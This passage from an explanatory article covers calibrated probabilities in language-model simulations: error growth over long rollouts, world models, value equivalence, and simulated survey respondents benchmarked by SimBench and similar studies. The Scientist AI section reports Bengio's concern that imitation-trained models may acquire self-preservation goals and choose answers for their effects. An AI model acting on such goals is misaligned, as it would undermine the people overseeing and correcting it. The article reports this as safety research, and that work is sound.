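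The objection does apply when a simulation makes claims about the real world. If a simulated historian cites an archive, or a simulation of a real town names its bakeries, readers may mistake inventions for facts. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. This work found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text will either produce some invalid outputs or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. An assistant can give up some of that range to avoid invalid outputs, but a simulator that does so suffers from mode collapse.

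### Which distribution is right for "a random city"?

Sometimes there is no agreed distribution for the probabilities to match. For example, a user might ask for a random city in a country that has three, with 900,000, 90,000 and 10,000 inhabitants. If every city should be equally likely, each gets 33%. If the model should instead pick an inhabitant at random and name that person's city, the shares are 90%, 9% and 1%. The total variation distance between these distributions is 0.57, so a model that matches one perfectly fails badly on the other. How often writers mention each city would give a third distribution, and how often people name each city when asked for a random one would give a fourth.

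Requiring calibration doesn't determine which probabilities a model should give, even after someone has picked a reference distribution. Under Kalai and Vempala's definition, a distribution is calibrated if it results from sorting the outcomes into groups and spreading each group's total evenly over its members. With the shares by population as the reference, 90%, 9% and 1% is calibrated, but so is 90%, 5% and 5%, and so is 33% for each. The last distribution uses no information about the cities except that there are three, much like a forecast that gives the same chance of rain every day.

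The objection is a good one against any score that assumes such a prompt has a single right answer, but it doesn't favour reported distributions. A model that writes down the odds for "a random city" also has to choose a reading. A report does let the user see which reading the model chose and correct it, while the user would need a thousand separate draws to discover this from the outcomes.

Some distributions are wrong on every reading, as with the random baby names, and in a simulation the surrounding text often narrows the choice further. If a story needs the birthplace of a randomly chosen citizen, weighting places by population is clearly better than weighting them equally. When the context leaves open two readings that would give different results, the person running the simulation has to choose between them, because training can't supply a preference that the user hasn't expressed.

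### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system built around the explicit probabilities of statements. Their main motive is safety. They fear that a model that imitates human writers will also pick up human goals, including self-preservation, so they want a system that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own.

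According to this argument, a model would not be trustworthy even if its imitation were perfectly calibrated. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the training text, a calibrated model learns how often people write it, but the user wants to know whether it is true. Telling the model to make only true statements doesn't help much, because the model has also learned from people who were given that instruction and sometimes lied or made mistakes.

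Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the observed data, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit well. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories according to their weights. Suppose two equally simple theories fit the data equally well, and an action has a 90% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. The system should report 45%, whereas a model trained in the ordinary way might settle on one theory and report 90% or zero. The paper describes the result as "probabilities of events instead of the probabilities of event descriptions". Given the world model, each question has one correct output, so the system cannot choose an answer for the effect it would have.

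Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, worked the idea out more formally. Before training, a program would rewrite ordinary text as records of who said what. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this author asserted that the Earth is flat", which is true whether or not the Earth is flat. The claim itself becomes a separate, unobserved statement whose probability the system has to estimate. One such unobserved fact can help explain what thousands of sources say, including the ones that are wrong. This addresses the gap between what people write and what is true, which Wagner and Abend see as the main obstacle to reading probabilities off text.

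The design is far from a working system. Bengio and colleagues state what the rewriting program must do but give no finished algorithm for it, and their claims of accuracy hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation. They also assume that skill at estimating hidden facts will carry over to subjects with hardly any direct observations in the training data, which has yet to be tested. Even the ideal output could be wrong, because it depends on the starting assumptions and the data. Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers to build an alternative to the leading companies' models, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian article from November 2026.

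Publishing a probability can also change how likely the event is. If a trusted system announces that a bank has a 5% chance of failing, savers stay calm and 5% may be right. If it announces 90%, they withdraw their money and 90% may also be right. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes that several values can typically remain true once announced, and proposes reporting a set of values in such cases. Bengio and colleagues instead have the system predict what would follow from each possible announcement, and leave the choice among the self-consistent ones to separate code with explicit rules that people can inspect.

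Scientist AI still needs calibrated sampling. Nobody can list every theory that might explain the data, so the world model has to sample them. The 2025 proposal suggests training it with generative flow networks, which train a network to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning would favour the object with the highest reward. If two theories deserve weights of 60% and 40% and the world model always samples the first, the second is left out of the average and the reported probability is wrong.

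## How errors in probability grow over a long simulation

A wrong probability does limited harm in a simulation that uses it once. But a long simulation may use hundreds of probabilities, and each outcome drawn becomes part of the text that later probabilities depend on. An error of one percentage point per step can grow into one of twenty-five points in the figure the user wants.

### From one step to many

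Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the correct one is at most $\varepsilon$. We can then pair simulated rollouts with real ones so that, as long as the two have agreed on every earlier step, they agree on the next with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. They still agree after *T* steps with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. The distance between the distributions of whole rollouts is therefore at most

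$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T \;\le\; T\varepsilon$$

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses similar reasoning to compare the distributions at any one step. When $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound on the left is about 0.10 after 10 steps, 0.45 after 60 and 0.63 after 100. The simpler bound, $T\varepsilon$, gives 0.10, 0.60 and 1, and is useless from 100 steps on because no distance can exceed 1.

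Both bounds are upper limits, so the actual error may be smaller. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel, and in some processes, earlier events have little or no effect on later ones. If each day's weather is independent of the day before, a one-point error in the daily chance of rain makes the forecast for day 100 wrong by one point, the same as for day 1. If a machine stays broken once it breaks, however, errors in its daily chance of breaking can add up.

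### A machine that fails on 2% of days

Suppose a machine has a 2% probability of failing on any day it is running. The probability of at least one failure in 60 days is $1 - 0.98^{60}$, or about 70%. The table compares this with the probabilities from simulators that draw one token a day, "running" or "failed".

| Simulator | Failure on a given day | At least one failure in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
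| Correct | 2% | 70% |
| Too low | 1% | 45% |
| Too high | 3% | 84% |
| Correct, but temperature 0.5 | 0.04% | 2.5% |
| Correct, but top-p 0.95 | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, "running" alone has a probability of 98%. This is above the 95% cutoff, so truncation deletes "failed" and the simulated machine never breaks, even though the model's own probabilities are perfect.

Over the whole rollout, the distance from reality is 0.25 for the simulator at 1%, below the ceiling of 0.45. For the truncated simulator it is 0.70, which equals the ceiling when $\varepsilon$ is 0.02.

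More rollouts don't correct these errors. A million runs of the second simulator would estimate its 45% very precisely, and a million runs of the last would contain no failures. Short tests can also miss the problem. In a hundred single-day draws, a simulator that gives failure a 1% chance per day produces no failures 37% of the time, and a correct one produces none 13% of the time, so a tester who sees no failures has learned little.

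For rare events, the ratio between the simulated and the correct probability matters more than the difference. Suppose the probability of a flood is 1 in 10,000 per day, but a model puts it at 1 in 20,000. The total variation distance is 0.00005 per day, which few tests would detect, but the simulated risk over a year is 1.8% instead of 3.6%. An insurer who set premiums from this simulation would charge about half of what the floods cost. A small average error across all outcomes is therefore poor evidence that a simulator's risk estimates are accurate.

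A model can also be calibrated for single days but wrong over 60 days. If half the machines in a factory fail on 1% of days and the other half on 3%, a model that gives every machine a 2% chance is calibrated on any day when all of them are running. It predicts that 70% of the machines will fail at least once in 60 days, but the correct share is 65%, the average of 45% for the first half and 84% for the second. The model is wrong because it treats its uncertainty about each machine's type as new randomness each day, when the type stays the same.

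### The simulation lemma

Agents use simulators to compare plans, so the error in a plan's estimated value matters too. In reinforcement learning, a plan is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Its value is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size. We can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the process continues after each step. The process then lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, which is 100 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Researchers call this average the effective horizon.

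Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved a result that they named the Simulation Lemma. They asked how accurate a model's probabilities must be for every policy to have nearly the same value in the model as in reality, and showed that the required accuracy rises only polynomially with the horizon and the number of states. Later authors usually turn the lemma around and bound the error in value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them exactly right, the version that Lobel and Parr give amounts to

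$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where *V* is the policy's true value, $\hat V$ its value in the model, and $\varepsilon$ the total variation distance per step. The horizon enters twice because there are about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps at which the model can go wrong, and each wrong step can cost up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ in later reward. Errors in the rewards themselves are less serious, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, and enter with only one factor of the horizon.

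With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, the error bound for a horizon of 10 steps is 0.09, or 0.9% of the largest possible value of 10. For a horizon of 100 steps, the bound is 9.9, or 9.9% of the largest possible value of 100.

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the horizon 100, the bound is 99 out of 100, which is almost no information. Lobel and Parr show that this is too pessimistic, because the usual proof in effect lets the model misplace more than all of its probability. Their own bound,

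$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

gives about 50 in this case, and about 9 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. It can't be improved, because one pair of systems reaches it exactly. One system earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other does the same but has a probability $\varepsilon$ of breaking at each step, after which it earns nothing. A simulator that omits a machine's failures is therefore as bad as the mathematics allows for an error of that size.

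An agent that picks the policy with the highest value under the model can do worse than the best policy by up to twice the bound, because the model may underestimate the best policy's value and overestimate the chosen one's.

### When a model continues its own text

The bound on whole rollouts counts a rollout as wrong from its first departure, whatever follows. A text simulator that draws one odd event may recover or may produce nonsense from then on, like the model with the junk token. One error can lead to others because the model was pretrained on text that people wrote, but in a rollout it has to continue its own text, including mistakes that no person would have made.

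Entropy calibration is a way to measure this. A model *q* is entropy calibrated if its average surprise at its own text equals its average surprise at human text, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability. If *p* is the distribution of human text, this means

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[-\ln q(y)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\ln q(y)]$$

The left side is the model's entropy, and the right side is its cross-entropy loss. Too much entropy tends to mean incoherent text, and too little tends to mean repetition. For a running machine, the simulator that gives failure a 1% probability doesn't pass the test, because its entropy is 0.056 per day and its loss is 0.102. But a simulator that gives failure a 50% probability would pass, because its entropy and loss are both 0.693. Passing the test is necessary for a faithful simulation but doesn't guarantee one.

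*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea and found that the models of the time failed badly. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a perplexity (roughly the number of equally plausible next words) of 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on its own long outputs.

They also proved how large the gap can be. Let $\delta$ be the model's average excess loss per token, *T* the length of the text and *M* the size of the vocabulary. After mixing in a share $\delta$ of uniformly random text, which rules out extremely small probabilities, the gap per token is at most

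$$\sqrt{2\delta(T+1)}\left(\ln M + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{T}\right)$$

Entropy per token can't exceed $\ln M$, so the bound is useless once $2\delta(T+1)$ reaches 1. With an excess loss of $\delta = 0.01$, this happens at $T = 49$ tokens, about the length of a short paragraph.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested whether larger models drift less, using four families of base models with about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. In general, entropy per token rose as the outputs grew longer, while the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly.

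The researchers fitted the calibration error as a power of model size. An exponent of 0 would mean that size makes no difference. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

| Model families | Material | Exponent | Error left in a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | Text | about 0 | 100% |
| Llama 2 and Pythia | Code | −0.2 | 63% |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Text | −0.13 | 74% |
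| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Code | −0.35 | 45% |

The exponent averaged about −0.05 for text and −0.3 for code across all the families. At −0.05, halving the error would take a model about a million times larger.

Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to how common rare items are. In their simplified theory, a model goes off track when it generates something it saw only once in training. If the *n*th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/n^{\alpha}$, the probability of generating such an item falls with the number of training examples *m* as $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. For text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is near 0 and the probability barely falls, because more data keeps adding new rare items. For the programming problems, $\alpha$ was about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. The match is good, but it rests on three datasets, and the developers of three of the four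 model families haven't published their training details.

Chatbots nevertheless write long, coherent answers. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures and instruction tuning both reduce entropy but raise the loss on human text, which means the model covers less of what people write. The largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy, although the pattern by size didn't hold in every family. Someone who wants a long simulation therefore has to choose between a base model that becomes too random as it goes on and a tuned model that may leave out part of what could happen.

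Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle, because a model can become entropy calibrated without any increase in loss if it lowers the probability of tokens that would lead to too much entropy later. Their procedure is impractical, since it needs a separate predictor for every token at every step. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, made a similar idea workable by looking only a limited number of steps ahead and computing the future entropy for just a few candidate tokens. Their method beat the usual truncation methods in creative writing, summarisation and mathematics, but those tasks don't test whether a machine that should fail on 2% of days does so in a simulation.

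### Language models as environments

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of a language model as an environment. GPT-4 had to predict the next state in 31 text games about everyday science, such as filling a cup from a tap. When the state changed, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9% of the time. It predicted the direct effects of actions better than changes the environment made by itself, such as the water rising once the tap was on. The paper calculates that after ten steps accuracy would be $0.599^{10}$, or less than 1%.

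GPT-4 is long out of date, and that figure is an extrapolation. The researchers gave the model the correct state before every prediction, and the calculation assumes that something changes at each step and that no error corrects itself. Accuracy was a sensible measure for these games because their rules were fixed and involved no chance, but it would be misleading in a random environment. If a real machine runs on 98% of days, a simulator that always reports it as running will match its record on 98% of days. A correct simulator, which draws each day's outcome with the right probability and independently of the record, will match on only $0.98^2 + 0.02^2$, or 96%. A benchmark that counted matches would therefore rank the simulator that never reports a breakdown above the correct one.

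Developers now train models for this role. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict the next observation from the history and the latest action, across seven domains including web search and the command line. The target is the observation that the real environment returned. If the environment is random, that observation is one of many possible outcomes, so a reward for matching it would favour predicting the most likely one, as with guesses about a biased coin.

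*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) explicitly defines the target as a distribution, with chance affecting both how an action changes the hidden state and what the agent then observes. It also points out that the state of a realistic environment may be too large for one prompt, so a fixed prompt can leave out information that determines the next observation. If the prompt omits the machine's maintenance log, the simulator can at best give the average failure rate for machines of that kind, and its rollouts will have the same fault as those for the factory with two types of machine.

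Long rollouts also require the simulator to remember earlier changes. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes how the simulator's predictions become the history for later steps, and how some changes don't appear in that history. For example, deleting a file may print nothing, but the file must be missing from every later listing. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that language-based world models become substantially less accurate as rollouts lengthen.

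### Does every probability have to be right?

There is a serious objection to all this: a simulator used for making decisions needs to be right only where the decisions depend on it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a precise form. Reinforcement learning computes values by repeating the Bellman update, which replaces the value of a state *s* with

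$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* the next state and *v* the current estimate of values. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions *v*, if they produce the same updates for all of them. Only averages enter the formula, so a model can have the wrong distribution and still be equivalent to reality.

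Suppose the machine's owner repairs it overnight at a cost of $1,000 per failure, so that expected repair costs are $20 a day. A model in which the machine never fails but costs exactly $20 every day is simpler and, for this purpose, value equivalent. Grimm and colleagues argue that this principle underlies the success of systems such as MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to plan in games using a model trained to predict values. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain continuity conditions, a model with no randomness can give correct one-step values even in a random environment.

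Experiments nevertheless suggest that calibrated probabilities often help. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) tested an agent that ordered perishable goods for a shop, using sales records of 100 popular items from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. A neural network forecast demand, and the agent chose orders by simulating five days ahead. The paper compared this agent with a version that used forecasts corrected to match observed frequencies.

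| | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Units wasted | 3,148 | 7,466 |
| Units short | 17,358 | 9,327 |
| Total | 20,506 | 16,793 |

The calibrated agent threw away more food but ran short much less often, and its total loss was 18% lower. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, calibration let an agent match the best earlier method with half the experience. Malik and colleagues concede that an uncalibrated model can work just as well if it ranks the actions correctly. They also prove that a calibrated model gives the correct value of a policy, but only as an average over the states the policy visits in the long run. A model that gave every machine the average failure rate could meet the theorem's conditions and still not help decide which machine to service.

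Voelcker and colleagues found a different problem in how such models learn. When the model is random, a MuZero-style loss equals the error in the average value plus the variance of the model's predicted values. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the model too certain. They subtract an estimate of the variance and call the corrected loss calibrated, meaning that the right model minimises it. In small random environments, the correction gave the most accurate values. In tests with simulated robots, the correction clearly helped a MuZero-style agent control a humanoid but made less difference for a dog. Random models did better than deterministic ones on the dog, but a deterministic model did best on the humanoid.

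All of these experiments score agents by average reward, the case that suits value equivalence best, but users may have other questions. For an owner with $2,000 in reserve, three failures in 60 days are too many. The probability of at least three is 12%, but it is zero in the model where the machine costs $20 a day. Grimm and colleagues prove that as the set of policies and functions grows, fewer models remain equivalent to reality, until only the true one is left. The exemption therefore applies when the developer knows in advance which decisions a simulator will serve. The developer of a language model that simulates whatever its users describe doesn't know this, and some users may want to know how often the machine breaks.

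## Simulated survey respondents and populations

Surveys measure how opinions vary as well as the average opinion. Suppose the residents of two towns rate a plan to ban cars from the main street, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). Everyone in the first town answers 3, while half the residents of the second answer 1 and half answer 5. A simulator whose respondents all answer 3 gets the average right for both towns, but it is wrong about every resident of the second. A council that relied on it would not learn that half of those residents strongly oppose the plan.

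Language models tend to understate how much people's responses vary. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which each player asks for 11 to 20 points and receives them, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one below the opponent's. Models almost always asked for 19 or 20, while people's requests varied much more, with a median of 17. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared 20 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, on 12 behavioural tasks. General-purpose models predicted the average response better than models trained on behavioural data, but tended to understate the diversity of responses.

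### SimBench

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) is the broadest test of population calibration so far. Its 20 datasets cover participants from more than 130 countries and include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality tests and ratings of jokes. Each test case pairs a description of a group with a multiple-choice question and compares the model's distribution over the options with the group's actual answers. *SimBench* has 7,167 cases about broad populations and 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

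If *P* is the human distribution, *Q* the model's and *U* the uniform distribution, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where TVD is the total variation distance. A perfect match scores 100, and giving every option the same probability scores 0. Suppose 70% of a group say yes and 30% say no. A model that gives yes 60% halves the error of the uniform guess and scores 50. A model that gives yes 100% picks the majority's answer but scores −50. The formula breaks down when people divide evenly, because the denominator is then zero, so Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset instead.

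They tested 45 models. The table shows some of the scores.

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | post-trained | 40.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | post-trained | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | post-trained | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | post-trained | 16.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | base | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | base | 1.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | post-trained | −21.4 |

Ten models scored below zero, meaning their predictions were worse than assuming that every answer was equally popular. The best model dates from early 2025 and is long out of date, but *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (November 2026) still cites its score of 40.8 as the top result.

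Larger models generally scored higher, but more reasoning did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 when it could reason first, and GPT-4.1's score fell from 34.6 to 33.1 with reasoning. Models did best on stated opinions and worse on choices between gambles and responses to moral dilemmas. On tests of Machiavellianism and belief in conspiracies, even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess.

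Simulating a narrower group was also harder. Scores fell by 9.9 points on average when the prompt specified how religious the group was, and by 1.2 points when it specified gender. The researchers chose questions on which groups differed most, so scores probably fall less on ordinary questions.

### When people disagree

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They sorted questions by the entropy of the human answers, scaled from 0 (unanimity) to 1 (an even split). Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94, and vanished at an entropy of about 0.8, or roughly a 76 to 24 split on a yes-or-no question. On the most divided questions, tuning made the models worse.

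The correlation is this strong because each group averages many questions, so it does little to predict the error on any single question. A regression on individual questions that also accounted for the model and the dataset explained only 17% of the variation in error.

To separate the causes, Hu and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, here the entropy of the model's answer, and a part that doesn't. Tuning lowered entropy by 0.11, and each additional unit of entropy was associated with a score 15.6 points higher, so the lost entropy lowered the score by about 1.74 points. They attribute the lost entropy to mode-seeking training. The remaining effect of tuning was a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute to better instruction-following, so the net gain was 4.72 points.

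Two features of the comparison complicate this account. First, a uniform guess is right when respondents divide evenly among the answers, so a base model can do well on divided questions without any information about the respondents. Second, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored only 1.2, hardly better than a uniform guess. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) mentions an earlier test of 43 models in which answers were close to random, which suggests that high alignment scores may partly reflect closeness to a uniform distribution.

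The other complication is that Hu and colleagues read the base models' token probabilities but asked the tuned models to report distributions, so the 4.72 points measure the combined effect of tuning and the change of method. When they used token probabilities for the tuned models too, every one scored much worse, and many fell far below zero. For a simulation that draws one answer per respondent, tuning probably does much more harm than the 1.74 points suggest.

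### Asking for the whole distribution

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) asked models to answer survey questions as a given group, such as Democrats or women, and compared three ways of getting the distribution of answers: from token probabilities, from a sequence of 30 answers in one output, and from a distribution the model reported. The questions came from American and international surveys and from a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read certain books. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers.

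| Model | Token probabilities | 30 answers in a row | Reported distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |

All three models' token probabilities were worse than a uniform guess, which has a distance of 0.363. The sequences were better, and part of their remaining error was unavoidable, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

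Choosing a better temperature cut GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama's only from 0.495 to 0.469. GPT-4's token probabilities evidently contained useful information about the group but were far too concentrated.

More recently, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found that models had lower error when asked for a distribution (0.011 to 0.023) than when they gave single answers (0.056 to 0.090). But Anthis and colleagues cite a study that found reported distributions "wildly inaccurate" in its setting. Meister and colleagues also asked people to estimate how groups would answer. On the American survey and the books, the average distance was 0.250 for people's estimates and 0.204 for GPT-4's. Meister and colleagues give little weight to this narrow lead because nobody would base a survey on people's guesses about each other.

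The models also relied on stereotypes. When told to answer as Democrats and asked how likely they were to read a given book, they gave "very likely" a 25% probability, but only 12% of the Democrats in the survey chose that answer. Showing the models a group's real answers to five similar questions reduced this error considerably.

These results weaken the case for calibrated token probabilities in surveys. If a researcher needs answers to only one multiple-choice question, the model can report a distribution, and a random number generator can draw each respondent's answer from it. Meister and colleagues recommend this for models whose samples are much worse than the distributions they report.

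The method can lose correlations between answers when each respondent answers several questions. Suppose the same half of a population supports both a new tax and a new railway. Drawing each answer separately from correct reported distributions would have only 25% of respondents supporting both, instead of 50%. The researcher could ask for the joint distribution, but the number of answer combinations doubles with every yes-or-no question. Alternatively, the model could report a new distribution for each respondent after every answer, which takes one request per answer. Free-text answers still depend on token probabilities.

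Drawing each respondent's answers directly from a model doesn't guarantee realistic correlations between those answers either. Anthis and colleagues cite a study in which correlations between personality traits, both positive and negative, were much stronger in models than in people.

### Likes and dislikes in Luxembourg

Many researchers judge simulated people by accuracy, the share of real actions that the model predicts correctly. This favours a simulator that never produces the less common action. If a reader likes 70% of comments and nothing in the comments shows which ones, a model that always predicts "like" gets the highest accuracy, but its simulated reader never dislikes anything.

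Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, tested the accuracy and answer-confidence calibration of two Ministral 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, in predicting reactions to comments on RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site. Each model saw 3 to 72 comments with a user's real reactions, then predicted whether that user would like or dislike another comment. Most comments were in Luxembourgish, and the models did not see the articles. The test covered 13,759 reactions by 783 users. The researchers compared the models with a simple baseline that uses the share of likes in a user's past reactions as the probability that they will like another comment.

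| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 59.0% | 0.064 | 66% | 63% |
| 3B | 49.1% | 0.165 | 66% | 65% |
| 8B | 53.6% | 0.200 | 75% | 72% |
| 3B, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 0.009 | 73% | 64% |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.006 | 78% | 66% |

Before fine-tuning, the 8B model did worse than the baseline on both measures. It was almost as confident when wrong as when right, and its Brier score of 0.294 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every reaction a probability of 50%. Likes made up 61% of the reactions in the data, so always predicting "like" would probably have been more accurate.

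The larger model was more accurate but less well calibrated than the smaller one, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have chosen the model with the less well calibrated probabilities.

Fine-tuning on 57,185 reactions by other users raised the 8B model's accuracy from 54% to 76% and cut its calibration error from 0.200 to 0.006. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached 69% accuracy without fine-tuning, but its interface doesn't give the token probabilities needed to check calibration.

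Schwager and colleagues also found that, with longer histories, the original models became more accurate but less confident. They treat this as further evidence that accuracy and confidence can diverge. For the 8B model, however, the change is an improvement because it narrowed the gap between the model's average confidence, which was about 74%, and its accuracy, which was 54%.

The study covers one family of small models, one website and two possible actions. The models always saw the user's real history instead of their own earlier predictions, so errors could not build up as they do in a long simulation. A model can have low calibration error over all users and still get the share of likes wrong for particular users or comments.

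### A model trained on human choices

Psychology experiments offer more behaviour to learn from. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of people's choices in 160 experiments. According to Anthis and colleagues, the resulting model, also called Centaur, outperformed existing cognitive models. Its internal activity also predicted people's brain scans more consistently than the original Llama model's did.

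Centaur's creators present it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) grants that it predicts behaviour remarkably well but raises theoretical objections to treating this as a sign that it works like a human mind. Someone who only wants to simulate more experiments like those in Psych-101 can ignore that dispute. It matters more for new kinds of questions, where two mechanisms that produce the same results on the old experiments may produce different ones.

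SimBench consists largely of questions unlike those in Psych-101, so Hu and colleagues used it to test how well Centaur generalises. Centaur scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for its base model and 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Centaur did better on questions where people disagreed more, while the instruction-tuned version did best where people agreed. This fits the finding in *BehaviorBench* that training on behavioural data preserves the spread of responses.

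The comparison again mixes methods, because Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for Centaur but asked the instruction-tuned model to report its distributions. Size didn't help Centaur either, since Minitaur, an 8-billion-parameter version, scored 14.5.

The two kinds of training seem to have different benefits, and Hu and colleagues suggest combining them. *BehaviorBench* reports that fine-tuning on diverse behavioural data can improve predictions of individuals and whole distributions at the same time.

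### Drift towards an ideal

Post-trained models can also get the average wrong in a consistent direction. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 separately for the average, the ideal, and the first number that comes to mind for a set of everyday quantities. For daily hours of television, the answers averaged 3.36, 1.85 and 3.25. In 24 of 36 categories, the answer to the third question was on the ideal side of the average. If both sides were equally likely, 24 or more would fall on the ideal side about 3% of the time.

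That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model may have been defaulting to small numbers. In 25 of the 36 categories, the number that came to mind averaged between 2 and 4, whatever the quantity. For calories eaten in a day it was 3.7, although GPT-4 put the average at 2,400. Since most of the ideals were below the average, small numbers would usually have counted as drift towards the ideal.

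An experiment with an invented hobby called "glubbing" avoids this problem because the researchers knew the true distribution. The prompt listed the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45. One version described glubbing as healthy and gave better grades to people who did more of it, while another gave better grades to people who did less. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in both versions, but when it was asked for numbers that came to mind, its answers shifted towards more hours in the first and fewer in the second.

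The published version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), reports the same drift in areas such as public health and economic trends. According to the project's website, *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, prompts meant to remove the bias left some of it in place, and its origin is still unclear.

People show a similar pull when asked for the first number that comes to mind, so a simulation of people answering that question should include it, but a simulation of how much television people watch should not. Researchers also can't assume that the model's pull matches the human one, because Sivaprasad and colleagues found no correlation between the two sets of values.

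Studies of simulated customers report similar results. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* cites work in which models drifted towards a hyperactive "positive average person", and other work in which simulated customers expressed half as much resistance as real people who didn't buy. A company that tested a product on such customers would overestimate its sales.

### Do the results carry over to new questions?

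A simulator that matches known surveys may still fail on a question nobody has asked, and new questions are the main reason to build one. Its training text may have included the known answers. Hu and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because most of their data is stored in academic archives in specialised file formats and even the best models scored only about 60 on a well-known set of American opinion surveys. These are good reasons to doubt memorisation, but they don't show that the same models would do well on a new topic.

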